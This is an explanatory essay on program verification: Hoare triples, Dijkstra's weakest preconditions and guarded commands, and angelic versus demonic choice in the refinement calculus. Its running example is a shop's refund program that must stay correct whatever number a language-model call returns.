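# Demonic choice, havoc and weakest preconditions: proving a program correct whatever an uncontrolled component returns

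## Programs that depend on an answer they do not control

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its author wants. Its textbook examples tend to be self-contained, such as a sorting routine whose every step appears in the program text. Many working programs, however, call a remote service, a library supplied without source code, or a language model, and then continue with whatever it returns. Such a step is an *external call*, meaning that its result comes from a component the program's author does not control.

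Predicate-transformer semantics and the refinement calculus, two closely related theories of programming from the 1970s, give an external call an exact meaning. The call may return any value, and the program is correct only if it succeeds for all of them. Both theories predate language models, but they apply to a model as well as to a database on someone else's server, because in either case the programmer has to write the next line of code without knowing the answer.

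### A refund program

Suppose a shop uses a language model to set the refund for a customer who complains. The program around the model has three lines.

```
r := ask(prompt);
if 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance) then pay := r else pay := 0;
balance := balance − pay
```

An assignment, written :=, computes the value on the right and stores it in the variable on the left. The variable prompt holds the text of the complaint and the shop's instructions, balance is the money left in the refund account, and cap is the most the shop will pay on one complaint. The first line stores the model's answer in r. The second sets pay to zero if the answer is negative or greater than the smaller of cap and balance.

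We assume that all amounts are whole numbers, that `ask` returns a whole number, and that the call changes only `r`. Any code that converts the model's text into a number is therefore part of the component. If the component could write to the balance directly, the second line would protect very little.

When the program ends, the shop wants this to hold: balance ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ pay ≤ cap.

### States, conditions and the Hoare triple

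A *state* is the values of all program variables at one moment. If we leave out the prompt, the refund program might start in the state balance = 30, cap = 50, r = 0, pay = 0. If the answer is 20, the first line changes r to 20, the second changes pay to 20 and the third changes balance to 10. A run is a sequence of states, and each statement takes the program from one state to the next.

A *condition* is a statement about a state, true in some states and false in others. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, uses conditions to describe sets of states. For example, balance ≥ 0 describes the set of all states in which the account is not overdrawn. A *postcondition* is a condition that the final state must satisfy, and a *precondition* is a condition on the initial state. A postcondition need not single out one final state, as Back and von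 Wright (1997) note in *Refinement Calculus*. Starting from a balance of 30, the shop's postcondition is true after a refund of 20 and also after a refund of nothing.

In 1969 Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, tied a program to a condition on each side of it. He wrote P{Q}R, where P is the precondition, Q the program and R the postcondition. Later authors mostly put the braces around the conditions, {P} Q {R}, and call the whole thing a *Hoare triple*. It means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q has finished. For the refund program the triple is

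{balance ≥ 0 and cap ≥ 0} refund program {balance ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ pay ≤ cap}.

If the precondition doesn't hold, the postcondition can be false whatever the model returns. For example, if the account starts at −10, no answer passes the test in the second line, so pay becomes 0 and the account stays at −10. We found the precondition above by inspecting the program, but Dijkstra's weakest preconditions let us calculate it.

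### Partial and total correctness

A Hoare triple can hold even if the program never terminates, as in Hoare's own worked example. The program divides x by y, both non-negative whole numbers, by repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions until what remains is smaller than y. Hoare proves, without any precondition, that when the loop ends, x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, and the remainder is less than y. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero forever and never returns a quotient. The triple still holds because the program never reaches a final state that could violate the postcondition.

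Hoare called the property he had proved a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness, and told readers to understand the notation with the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". A program might fail to do so because of an infinite loop or because of the limits of the machine, such as the range of numbers, the size of storage or a time limit set by the operating system.

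A program is *partially correct* for a given precondition and postcondition if every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition either ends in a state satisfying the postcondition or never ends. It is *totally correct* if, in addition, every such run ends. Partial correctness alone can be very weak, because a program that loops forever is partially correct for any postcondition.

The refund program has no loop, so only the call to ask can stop it from finishing. If the server behind ask never replies, the program waits at its first line forever. It is still partially correct. That protects the account, since a program that hangs there pays nobody, but it doesn't help a customer who is owed a refund. Total correctness also requires that ask always return some value, however bad. Most of the theory is about total correctness. Back (1980), in *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements*,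 sets partial correctness aside from the start, and Back and von Wright treat a run that never ends as a failure, because putting off a task indefinitely does not get it done. The rest of this example therefore assumes that ask returns a value.

### Three tests and a slip

The usual way to gain confidence in the refund program is to test it. With balance = 30 and cap = 50, we could run it on three answers: 20, an ordinary refund; −5, which makes no sense as a refund; and 10,000, which the shop could not afford to pay. The program pays 20, 0 and 0, and the postcondition is true each time.

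Suppose the second line mistakenly compared r with cap alone, without accounting for the balance. The table shows what both versions do with the three answers and a fourth.

| Answer | pay, as written | balance afterwards | pay, with the slip | balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| −5 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 30 | 40 | −10 |

The first three rows show no difference between the versions. The faulty version overdraws the account for every answer from 31 to 50 and behaves correctly for all others. If the tester had started with a balance of 100, no answer would have exposed the fault, because the cap would have stopped any payment large enough to overdraw the account.

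A careful tester would try values near the boundaries, and in three lines of code that would probably catch the mistake. But if r is a 64-bit integer, it has about 18 quintillion possible values for each combination of balance and cap, and in a longer program the boundaries are much harder to see. Hoare described in 1969 how a programmer tries a reasonably wide variety of cases, finds that the program seems to work on them, and then believes that it always will.

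External calls are harder to test because the tester chooses an ordinary program's inputs, but in real use the component determines what ask returns. Running the program a thousand times against the live model only samples the answers that model gives to those prompts this week. The provider may replace the model next month, or a customer may write a complaint unlike any in the test set. The tester can and should swap the model for a stub (a stand-in that returns numbers from a list), but somebody has to choose the list, so the trouble with 40 comes back.

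In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) calls it his basic mistake to have set proof in opposition to testing, when both are ways of gathering evidence and each supports the other. He makes an exception for the vulnerabilities that hackers exploit, which he thought no reasonable test strategy could remove and only automatic analysis of the program text could find. An external call seems closer to that case than to ordinary bugs, because someone other than the tester decides which value it returns, even when nobody is attacking the shop.

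### Correct for every answer

Testing checks the refund program only for the return values that somebody tried. Proving it correct for every value the call could return means, roughly, proving that the Hoare triple above still holds when the first line is replaced by r := v, for each whole number v. The proof treats v as an arbitrary number, so the work depends on how many cases the program text distinguishes (here two, since an answer either passes the test or fails it) rather than on the 18 quintillion possible values.

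The theory considers "every value" because the programmer does not know which one the component will return. It does not assume that language models are random or malicious. Back and von Wright discuss this for computing systems in general. A component may be completely deterministic inside, they write, and still look arbitrary to the program that calls it, because the information that settles its choice is hidden. It may also depend on a random process or on timing. The calling program cannot distinguish these cases and does not need to. They call such a choice *demonic*, after an imagined opponent who picks whatever suits the program least. The real component need not be hostile, they say, but the calling program has no influence on its choice, so a programmer who wants certainty has to prepare for the worst.

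Programmers did not always find it natural to reason about programs whose text does not fully determine their behaviour. Dijkstra admits to "a considerable mental resistance" to the idea. He had worked mostly on hardware that did little self-checking, where a program behaving differently on two runs was a strong sign of a broken machine. He says he could never have found his calculus without overcoming this resistance.

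Such a proof does not depend on which component answers the call. The shop can change its model or provider, and customers can write whatever they like in their complaints, without anyone having to recheck the proof, as long as the assumptions about the call hold and the machine runs the program as written. No number of tests against one model can establish that. But the proof covers only the postcondition, and the shop's postcondition does not mention the customer. A model that answers 30 to the first complaint of the day empties the account, whatever the complaint and whoever made it, and the postcondition still holds. The one-line program pay := 0 also satisfies it, without calling a model. Hoare's remark in 2009 that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself" applies to programs like this one, where the programmer has left the part people care about most,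 whether the right customer gets the right amount, to the component.

### Where the ideas come from

This line of work begins with a 1969 paper by Hoare, who credits his treatment largely to Robert Floyd, who had done the same for flowcharts. Hoare gave preconditions sufficient to rule out a wrong result. In 1975 Dijkstra asked for the condition both necessary and sufficient for a program to terminate with a right one, and he let programs contain unresolved choices. Back's 1978 doctoral thesis, revised for a 1980 tract, added a nondeterministic assignment to Dijkstra's language so that it could express both a specification and the program that meets it, and defined refinement as a relation between the two. Back and von Wright report that hardly anyone took this up for almost a decade. In 1988 Carroll Morgan published a paper on the specification statement, which states what a missing piece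 of program must achieve at the place where the code will go. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) reprint the paper in *On the Refinement Calculus* and credit Back with being the first to extend Dijkstra's language in this way. Back and von Wright's 1998 book recast programs as contracts between agents who choose independently. Languages used for mechanical verification now have syntax for nondeterministic assignment. One is Boogie, which Leino's *This is Boogie 2* describes as a common intermediate language for verifiers of many source languages. The Boogie statement "havoc x" assigns an arbitrary value to x, according to ETH Zurich's lecture slides *boogie and boogaloo*. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes an asterisk on the right of the assignment, and the *Statements* chapter of the reference manual says that x then receives an "arbitrary but type-correct" value.

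## Weakest preconditions: what must hold before a program runs

The refund program is so short that we could find its precondition, balance ≥ 0 and cap ≥ 0, by looking at it. Longer programs need a method of calculation. Dijkstra's method, published in 1975, starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the program, one statement at a time, to reach a condition on the initial state.

In formulas, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The formula P ⇒ Q, read "P implies Q", is false only in states where P is true and Q is false.

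### Weakest, and weakest liberal

For the assignment x := x + 1 with the postcondition x > 10, where x is a whole number, the precondition x > 20 is sufficient, but it excludes x = 15, from which the program also succeeds. The precondition x > 9 holds for exactly the starting values from which the program succeeds. One condition is weaker than another if it is true wherever the other is true and also in some other states, so x > 9 is the weakest sufficient precondition.

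Dijkstra writes wp(S, R) for the *weakest precondition* of a program S with respect to a postcondition R. It is true of exactly those initial states from which S is certain to end in a state satisfying R. The precondition in a Hoare triple only has to be sufficient, but wp(S, R) is also necessary. The triple {P} S {R}, read as total correctness, therefore holds exactly when P ⇒ wp(S, R) is true in every state. We can prove a triple by first calculating wp(S, R), which is mechanical as long as S has no loops, and then proving the resulting implication, which no longer contains the program text.

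For a fixed program S, wp turns each postcondition R into a condition on the initial state. Dijkstra calls such a function a *predicate transformer* ("predicate" means condition), and he holds that we know a program's meaning well enough if we can derive wp(S, R) for any R.

The *weakest liberal precondition*, wlp(S, R), is true of exactly those initial states from which S, if it ends, ends in a state satisfying R. Unlike wp, it does not guarantee that S ends, so wp is used for total correctness and wlp for partial correctness. Hoare's division program never ends when y = 0, so that initial state satisfies wlp for his postcondition but not wp.

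### Rules for single statements

The statement skip does nothing, so whatever we want afterwards must already be true:

wp(skip, R) = R. For example, wp(skip, x > 10) = (x > 10).

For an assignment, we copy R and replace every occurrence of the variable by the expression on the right:

wp(x := E, R) = R with E in place of x. For example, wp(balance := balance − pay, balance ≥ 0) = (balance − pay ≥ 0).

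The weakest precondition of x := E is R with E substituted for x, though many people expect the substitution to go the other way. R describes the state after the assignment, when x has the value that E had before it, so a condition on the new value of x is a condition on the old value of E. The result can be a condition that no state satisfies. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, a thesis chapter from RWTH Aachen University, gives the example wp(x := 5, x ≤ 0) = (5 ≤ 0) = false.

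For two statements in sequence, the first has to end in a state from which the second succeeds:

wp(S; T, R) = wp(S, wp(T, R)). For example, wp(x := x + 1; x := 2x, x > 10) = wp(x := x + 1, 2x > 10) = (2(x + 1) > 10) = (x > 4).

The last statement comes first in the calculation, which is why the method runs backwards.

### Guarded commands

Dijkstra's language has no if-then-else. Its building block is the *guarded command* B → S, a statement S with a condition B, the *guard*, in front of it. The machine may execute S only if B is true at that moment. An alternative statement collects several guarded commands:

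```
if B1 → S1 ▯ B2 → S2 ▯ … ▯ Bn → Sn fi
```

The machine executes one branch whose guard is true. If several guards are true, it may take any one of them, regardless of their order in the text. If no guard is true, the program *aborts*, which counts as failure. An ordinary "if B then S else T" becomes `if B → S ▯ ¬B → T fi`, where exactly one guard is true in every state. Apt and Olderog (2023), in *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands*, identify John McCarthy's 1963 conditional expression as a precursor. It also allowed several conditions to be true at once, but it always took the first true one, whereas Dijkstra's construct can take any of them.

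His rule for the alternative statement is

wp(if … fi, R) = (B1 ∨ … ∨ Bn) ∧ (for all i: Bi ⇒ wp(Si, R)).

The first half of the condition rules out an abort, and the second half covers every branch that could run. For example, wp(if x > 0 → x := x − 1 fi, x ≥ 0) = (x > 0) ∧ (x > 0 ⇒ x − 1 ≥ 0), which for whole numbers simplifies to x > 0. The state x = 0 fails this precondition even though it satisfies the postcondition, because the program would abort there.

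The 1975 paper also has a guarded loop, whose rule needs the treatment of termination that comes later.

### The maximum of two numbers

Dijkstra uses the rule to derive a program as well as to check one. He wants to set m to the larger of x and y, leaving x and y alone. The postcondition R is

(m = x ∨ m = y) ∧ m ≥ x ∧ m ≥ y.

One way to make m = x true is the assignment m := x. To see when it achieves all of R, he calculates its weakest precondition:

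wp(m := x, R) = (x = x ∨ x = y) ∧ x ≥ x ∧ x ≥ y = (x ≥ y).

So m := x is right exactly when x ≥ y, and he takes that condition as its guard. The program `if x ≥ y → m := x fi` never gives a wrong answer, but it aborts when x is smaller than y. It needs another branch. The obvious candidate is m := y, and the same calculation gives the guard y ≥ x:

```
if x ≥ y → m := x
▯  y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

Each branch's guard is that branch's weakest precondition, and at least one of the two guards is true for any pair of numbers, so the weakest precondition of the whole statement is true in every state. Dijkstra notes that this also proves that two numbers always have a maximum.

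If x = y, both guards are true and the machine may take either branch. Here it does not matter, since m ends up with the same value. To see why the rule still has to say "for all i", suppose a careless programmer had written true for both guards. The rule then gives

(x ≥ y) ∧ (y ≥ x) = (x = y).

The careless program is correct only if the two numbers are equal, because otherwise the machine may pick the smaller one. If the rule had "for some i" instead, the careless program would count as correct from every state, because one of its branches is always right. That would make sense only if somebody picked the branch in the program's favour, a reading the theory also uses and calls angelic choice. The programmer does not know which of the open branches will run, so all of them must work.

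### Calculating the refund program

We can now do for the refund program what inspection did before. The postcondition is balance ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ pay ≤ cap. The last line, balance := balance − pay, turns it into balance − pay ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ pay ≤ cap, or more briefly

0 ≤ pay ≤ min(cap, balance).

The second line has two branches. For pay := r, the weakest precondition is 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance), which is the very test that guards the branch. For pay := 0 it is 0 ≤ min(cap, balance), which means balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0. If the test succeeds, both cap and balance are at least r and so cannot be negative. In both cases, then, the condition comes down to

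balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0.

The condition no longer mentions r. Whatever number v the component returns, the first line acts like r := v, and substituting v for r leaves the condition unchanged. The precondition we guessed is sufficient whatever the component returns, and we now know that no weaker one is.

With the slip, where the second line compares r with cap alone, r does not drop out. The first branch now contributes

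0 ≤ r ≤ cap ⇒ 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance).

With balance = 30 and cap = 50, this condition is false for every r from 31 to 50, the values that overdraw the account, and true for all others. We find these values without having to choose a test input such as 40.

### Choosing between two statements

Write "S or T" for a program that executes either S or T, with nothing in the text to settle which. In guarded commands it is `if true → S ▯ true → T fi`. The first half of Dijkstra's rule is then true, and "true ⇒ wp(S, R)" is the same as wp(S, R), so we are left with

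wp(S or T, R) = wp(S, R) ∧ wp(T, R).

Suppose the component behind ask can return only 20 or 40, the cap is 50, and the program contains the faulty test. Both answers pass that test. An answer of 20 requires balance ≥ 20, and an answer of 40 requires balance ≥ 40. The weakest precondition is the conjunction of these conditions, which is balance ≥ 40.

A starting balance of 30 fails this condition, but the program still ends in a state satisfying R if the answer is 20. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning* points out that failing the weakest precondition means something different once a program can make choices. If a *deterministic* program (one whose initial state determines everything it does) starts outside its weakest precondition, it is certain not to end in a state satisfying R. If a *nondeterministic* program, which may behave in several ways from the same state, starts outside its weakest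 precondition, it is only not guaranteed to end in such a state.

The chapter also warns against assigning a probability, such as one half, to the choice. The word "or" shows which outcomes are possible but not how often they occur. If the component returned 20 in 999 calls out of 1,000, the weakest precondition would still be balance ≥ 40. The weakest precondition therefore leaves out information that would help a shop decide whether to keep a component, and reasoning about frequencies requires a different calculus.

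### Dijkstra's four properties

Dijkstra lists four properties that wp has for every program in his language. Each follows from what wp means.

1. *Excluded miracle*: wp(S, false) = false. No state satisfies the condition false, so S cannot end in one, and no initial state can ensure that it does.
2. *Monotonicity*: if P ⇒ Q in every state, then wp(S, P) ⇒ wp(S, Q) in every state. If S is certain to end in a state satisfying P, that state satisfies Q as well.
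3. *Conjunction*: wp(S, P) ∧ wp(S, Q) = wp(S, P ∧ Q). If every final state satisfies P and every final state satisfies Q, then every final state satisfies both, and the reverse is just as plain.
4. *Disjunction, for deterministic S only*: wp(S, P) ∨ wp(S, Q) = wp(S, P ∨ Q). A deterministic program that ends has a single final state. If that state satisfies P ∨ Q, it satisfies P or it satisfies Q, and we can say which from the initial state.

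The third property lets us prove a long postcondition one piece at a time. For the shop, one person could prove balance ≥ 0 and another 0 ≤ pay ≤ cap, and together they would have proved the whole postcondition.

For nondeterministic programs half of the fourth property survives. If P is certain, or Q is certain, then P ∨ Q is certain, by monotonicity. The other direction fails, and the program "x := 0 or x := 1" is enough to show it:

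- wp(x := 0 or x := 1, x = 0) = (0 = 0) ∧ (1 = 0) = false
- wp(x := 0 or x := 1, x = 1) = (0 = 1) ∧ (1 = 1) = false
- wp(x := 0 or x := 1, x = 0 ∨ x = 1) = true ∧ true = true

The value of x will be either 0 or 1, but nobody can promise which.

The failure is a reliable sign of nondeterminism, because a deterministic program never shows it. In the other direction, suppose S always ends when it starts from some state, and has two possible final states from there. Let P be true of one of these final states only, and let Q be ¬P. Then P ∨ Q is certain and neither part is, so the equation fails. (If S might also run forever from that state, wp is false for every postcondition and the equation holds trivially.)

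In June 1974, Dijkstra stated the fourth property for all programs, but only as an implication, in an earlier draft of the paper titled *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and a calculus for the derivation of programs*. The published version states the full equation for deterministic programs.

Because disjunction fails, a program that tests the answer from an external call needs a branch for each result. After r := ask(prompt), the answer is certain to either pass the shop's test or fail it, but the programmer cannot guarantee which. If the programmer wrote only the branch for passing, as a single guarded command, the program would abort on the first answer that failed.

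### The set of possible outcomes

Behind the formulas is a simple picture. From a given initial state, a program has a set of possible outcomes, and each outcome is either a final state or an endless run. Harrison (1998), in *Formalizing Dijkstra*, built this picture in HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and defined both transformers from it:

- wlp(S, R) is true of an initial state if every possible final state satisfies R.
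- wp(S, R) is true of it if, in addition, an endless run is not among the possible outcomes.

It follows that wp(S, R) = wlp(S, R) ∧ wp(S, true), since wp(S, true) is true exactly where S is certain to end.

HOL proved the second, third and fourth properties from these definitions almost automatically. The first property is equivalent to the assumption that the set of outcomes is never empty. A statement with no outcomes would satisfy every postcondition, even false, because no outcome could violate it. No statement in Dijkstra's language behaves like this, though later versions of the theory deliberately allow such statements.

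The following table applies the two definitions to four small programs, counting an abort as a run that never ends.

| Program | Possible outcomes | wp for x = 1 | wlp for x = 1 | wlp for x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x := 1 | x = 1 | true | true | false |
| x := 0 or x := 1 | x = 0, x = 1 | false | false | false |
| abort | endless run | false | true | true |
| x := 1 or abort | x = 1, endless run | false | true | false |

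In the last two rows, wp is false for every postcondition, so only wlp tells them apart. Dijkstra noted in the 1974 draft that for initial states where a program is not certain to end, its predicate transformer gives no information about the states it might end in. In the published paper he doesn't care about such initial states. A programmer with an unreliable server might care about them, because wp doesn't distinguish a component that hangs once a year from one that always hangs.

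Even Dijkstra made a mistake with weakest preconditions in his 1976 book *A Discipline of Programming*. For a given R, a program S can end with R true, end with R false, or never end. Any combination of one or more of these outcomes may be possible, which makes seven cases, and Dijkstra wrote a formula for each. For "may or may not end" he used ¬wp(S, true), but that formula is also true if S certainly never ends, so his supposedly separate cases overlapped. Harrison noticed the error when HOL's automatic prover had spent ten seconds on a claim that should have been trivial. The corrected formula, ¬(wp(S, true) ∨ wlp(S, false)), means that S is neither certain to end nor certain to run forever. Harrison suspects that nondeterministic machines are less intuitive than Dijkstra's confident prose makes them seem.

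A more basic complaint came in 1978 from Harel and Pratt, in *Nondeterminism in Logics of Programs*. They argue that wp packs four separate claims into one symbol: every final state satisfies R, at least one final state exists, no run goes on forever, and no run gets stuck with all its guards false. They wanted to keep these apart, and they showed that the bundle fits only one way of executing a program. Consider

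```
(x := 0 or x := 1); if x = 1 → skip fi
```

A machine that picks a branch and carries on may pick x := 0 and then abort, so wp is false even for the postcondition true. A machine that backs up after a dead end and tries the other branch would always finish. Harel and Pratt conclude that total correctness has no definite meaning for a nondeterministic program until we say how the machine runs it, and that Dijkstra's wp describes the first machine. I think they are right that wp assumes a way of running the program, but for external calls we want the first machine, because the shop can ignore an answer and ask again but cannot go back and make the component choose differently.

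### What Dijkstra gained by allowing nondeterminism

Dijkstra at first resisted nondeterministic programs, as did others. The 1974 draft quotes Hoare's warning that a system permitting them "presents dreadful problems to the maintenance engineer". Dijkstra replied that this depends on the environment. A result that nobody can reproduce points to a broken machine only where all programs are supposed to be deterministic. Elsewhere it may just mean that the user has written a nondeterministic program.

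He stopped resisting nondeterminism before he found the calculus. He later wrote that allowing only deterministic programs would have destroyed the calculus's simplicity and elegance. The maximum program is a small example. With if-then-else, the programmer has to choose between the tests x ≥ y and x > y, though nothing in the problem favours either. The derivation above produced both guards directly, and removing their overlap would have added work for no gain. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) similarly describes his motive as leaving arbitrary choices to the implementation and restoring a symmetry that if-then-else lacks. Leaving a choice open can also make a program faster. Harel and Pratt imagine a machine that stores an integer in four bytes. Setting x to a particular even number takes four operations, but if any even number will do, the machine only needs to set the lowest byte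 to zero.

By 1976 Dijkstra had come to regard nondeterminacy as "the normal situation" and determinacy as a not very interesting special case. Apt and Olderog, however, went through the examples in his 1975 paper and found no convincing reason to embrace nondeterminism. The maximum program and a small sorting program allow a choice, but the result is the same either way. Only one example, which finds the position of a largest value in a list, can return different answers, and only when several values tie. In the 1976 book they found few programs with overlapping guards, and only two with more than one possible result.

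They look to later work for the reasons for its influence, above all work on programs that run in parallel. The programmer doesn't control the order in which the parts of such a program take their steps, so the program is correct only if every order works. Harel and Pratt had already mentioned another case in 1978, the unpredictable behaviour of external physical devices. Both cases seem to me much better arguments for the "for all i" than the maximum of two numbers. Dijkstra could have broken the tie in the maximum program himself and chose not to, whereas the author of the refund program cannot decide what ask returns.

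## Demonic and angelic choice

Whether all of a program's open branches must succeed, or only one, depends on who picks the branch. Back and von Wright therefore treat a program as a contract between agents, each of which can change the state and make its own decisions, and they label every choice with the agent who makes it.

### Contracts

In the refund program, the shop's code is one agent and the component behind ask is another. The contract fixes the order of the steps and the options at each step. An assignment such as balance := balance − pay involves no choice, so it doesn't matter which agent carries it out.

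Back and von Wright take the side of one agent, "our agent", whose goal is the postcondition, and ignore the other agents' goals. Two sides are enough for any number of agents, because those that work with ours towards the postcondition count as part of it and the rest count as a single other agent. If the shop also called a currency service, the service and the model would together count as one opponent.

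Our agent is the *angel* and the other agent is the *demon*. These roles depend on whose program we are writing. The shop's programmer doesn't know what the model will return, so the model is the demon in the shop's proof. In the proof of the provider's server, the shop is the demon, because it may send any prompt the interface allows and the server has to handle it. Back and von Wright describe this swap for clients and servers in general.

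### One choice, made by either side

Write S ⊔ T for an *angelic choice*, where our agent picks S or T, and S ⊓ T for a *demonic choice*, where the other agent picks. The program written "S or T" earlier is S ⊓ T, so its rule is the one we already have. The angelic rule has "or" where the demonic one has "and":

wp(S ⊔ T, R) = wp(S, R) ∨ wp(T, R)

wp(S ⊓ T, R) = wp(S, R) ∧ wp(T, R).

Take x := x + 1 and x := x + 2 with the postcondition x = 2. The first assignment succeeds from x = 1 and the second from x = 0, so

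wp(x := x + 1 ⊔ x := x + 2, x = 2) = (x = 1 ∨ x = 0)

wp(x := x + 1 ⊓ x := x + 2, x = 2) = (x = 1 ∧ x = 0) = false.

From x = 0, the angel adds 2 and satisfies the postcondition, while the demon would add 1 and violate it. With the weaker postcondition x = 1 ∨ x = 2, the angel can succeed from −1, 0 or 1. If the demon chooses, success is guaranteed only from x = 0, where both assignments satisfy the postcondition.

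The symbols come from lattice theory. If we rank contracts by how much our agent can achieve with them, S ⊔ T is the *join* of S and T, the lowest-ranked contract at least as good as both. S ⊓ T is their *meet*, the highest-ranked contract no better than either.

Angelic choice breaks the conjunction property, one of Dijkstra's four. With x := 0 ⊔ x := 1, the angel can guarantee x = 0 or guarantee x = 1, but not both at once. Two people can therefore no longer prove half of a postcondition each, since their proofs might rely on different choices by the angel. Monotonicity holds for both angelic and demonic choice.

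Something on our side has to make each angelic choice, and it may be a person. In a text editor, for example, the user is the angel and picks from a menu. Back and von Wright model this with an angelic version of Dijkstra's alternative statement, in which the guards show which menu items are enabled. The user needs only one enabled item that leads to the goal.

A search procedure can also make angelic choices. Apt and Olderog describe a 1967 proposal by Robert Floyd for programs that guess, with placing eight queens on a chessboard as an example. For each column, the program picks a row from 1 to 8, and it fails if the new queen attacks an earlier one. The program is correct if some run succeeds, and Floyd showed how to convert such a program mechanically into one that backtracks when it fails. The same program is useless under demonic choice, because the demon can make it fail by choosing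 row 1 every time.

The programmer can also make the angelic choice before the program runs. Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, uses angelic choice for implementation details that are still open, and turns the angel's winning moves into program text.

The component behind ask fits none of these cases. *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) likewise treats choice as demonic when it comes from an external agent that the programmer does not control, and as angelic when the programmer controls it. Occasionally, one good option does show that the others are good too. *All for One and One for All* (2025) proves a parallel program safe by checking a single order of its steps, but only for programs whose safety does not depend on the order.

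### Choosing from a relation

An agent often has more than two options, and the options may depend on the state. A relation A specifies the allowed final states for each initial state. In the *angelic update* {A}, our agent picks one of these final states, and in the *demonic update* [A], the other agent picks.

- wp({A}, R) is true of an initial state if *some* final state that A allows from there satisfies R.
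- wp([A], R) is true of it if *every* final state that A allows from there satisfies R.

If A allows no final state, the angelic condition ("some") is false and the demonic condition ("every") is true. In terms of contracts, an agent who must move but cannot has broken the contract, and the other side wins.

When only one variable changes, we can write x' for its new value and b for the condition that limits it. The rules become

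wp({x := x' | b}, R) = for some x': b ∧ (R with x' in place of x)

wp([x := x' | b], R) = for all x': b ⇒ (R with x' in place of x).

Suppose the demon may set x to any whole number greater than x + y, and we want x > y afterwards. The second rule requires every x' > x + y to be greater than y, which is true exactly when x ≥ 0. If the angel makes the choice instead, we can always get x > y, because the angel can pick a number greater than both x + y and y.

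Back and von Wright combine the two updates in a contract between a user and a square-root package:

```
{x, e := x', e' | x' ≥ 0 ∧ e' > 0};
[x := x' | −e ≤ x − x'² ≤ e]
```

The user picks a number x and a tolerance e. The package then replaces x by any value whose square is within e of the original x. For x = 2 and e = 0.1, it may return 1.4, 1.42 or −1.4. The contract allows some negative answer for every x and e the user can pick, so the weakest precondition for x ≥ 0 is false. A real package would almost certainly return the positive root, but a program that relies on this assumes something the contract doesn't guarantee.

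### Games and winning strategies

Once every choice belongs to either the angel or the demon, we can treat the contract as the rules of a game. The angel tries to reach a final state that satisfies the postcondition, and the demon tries to prevent it. A position in the game, which Back and von Wright call a *configuration*, consists of the current state and the part of the program still to run. A *strategy* for the angel specifies a move for every configuration in which it is the angel's turn. It is a *winning strategy* if the angel wins by following it, whatever the demon does.

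Their worked example has a single variable x, which starts at 0, and the angel wants to end with x = 2 or x = −2. An upward move is always the demon's. It raises x to a larger value, at most 2, and is legal only if x is not negative. A downward move is always the angel's. It lowers x to a smaller value, at least −2, and is legal only if x is not positive. The demon begins by picking one of two games:

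- *Up first.* The demon moves up. The angel then decides whether to move down itself or to make the demon move up again.
- *Down last.* The angel decides whether to move down itself or to make the demon move up. After that the angel must move down.

If the demon picks "up first", the angel makes the demon move up again, from 1 to 2, where the demon has no legal move and loses. If the demon picks "down last", the angel moves to −1 and then to −2. So the angel has a winning strategy from x = 0. It has no winning strategy for the goal x = 1 or x = −1, because the demon can pick "up first" and move to 1. The angel cannot move down from there, and another upward move takes x to 2.

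Back and von Wright prove that the angel has a winning strategy from an initial state exactly when that state satisfies wp(S, R). We can therefore calculate who wins without listing the plays. For this example they calculate that the angel can win only from x = 0, but their rules give every whole number except 1. If x starts at 5, the demon has no legal upward move, and the angel can demand an upward move in either game. As with Dijkstra's seven cases, the mistake comes from overlooking what happens when somebody cannot move or finish.

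### Who moves first

Let one player set x to 0 or 1 and the other set y to 0 or 1. The angel controls y and wants x = y. If the demon moves first, the angel copies it:

wp((x := 0 ⊓ x := 1); (y := 0 ⊔ y := 1), x = y)
= wp(x := 0 ⊓ x := 1, x = 0 ∨ x = 1)
= true.

If the angel moves first, the demon picks the other number:

wp((y := 0 ⊔ y := 1); (x := 0 ⊓ x := 1), x = y)
= wp(y := 0 ⊔ y := 1, 0 = y ∧ 1 = y)
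= false.

If the demon chooses x first, the angel needs only a y that is right for that x, but if the angel chooses first, it needs a single y that is right for every x, and there isn't one. The refund program works because, like the angel choosing second, it runs its test after the call, so the result can depend on the model's answer. A program that had to set aside the exact refund before calling the model would fail, because no single amount would be right for every answer.

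Back and von Wright prove that any contract can be rewritten as an angelic update followed by a demonic one, which is surprising because the order of choices matters. More exactly, they prove this for every monotonic predicate transformer that their logic can express. In the rewritten game, the angel picks a condition rather than a value. It may pick any condition that it could guarantee under the original contract, and the demon then picks any state that satisfies that condition. If wp(S, R) holds, the angel picks R itself and wins. Conversely, if the angel can pick a condition that implies R, it can guarantee R in the original game by monotonicity.

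In the copying game where the demon sets x first, the angel can start the rewritten version by promising that x and y will either both be 0 or both be 1, because it will get to copy x. The demon then picks one of these two states. The rewriting replaces the angel's later replies with a promise at the start. The rewritten version still needs both kinds of update, since a single relation can express angelic choice or demonic choice but not both, as *Angelic Processes* (2015) notes.

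### What the demon may see

A configuration contains the whole current state, so the demon's choice can depend on every program variable, including those the program never passed to the component. The call ask(prompt) sends only the prompt, but the demon may still choose r based on the value of balance.

For a single call, we have to prove the same thing whether or not the component can read the balance, because the proof must cover every combination of balance and returned value. With the faulty test, a component that always returns 40 without reading the balance still causes an overdraft when the balance is 30.

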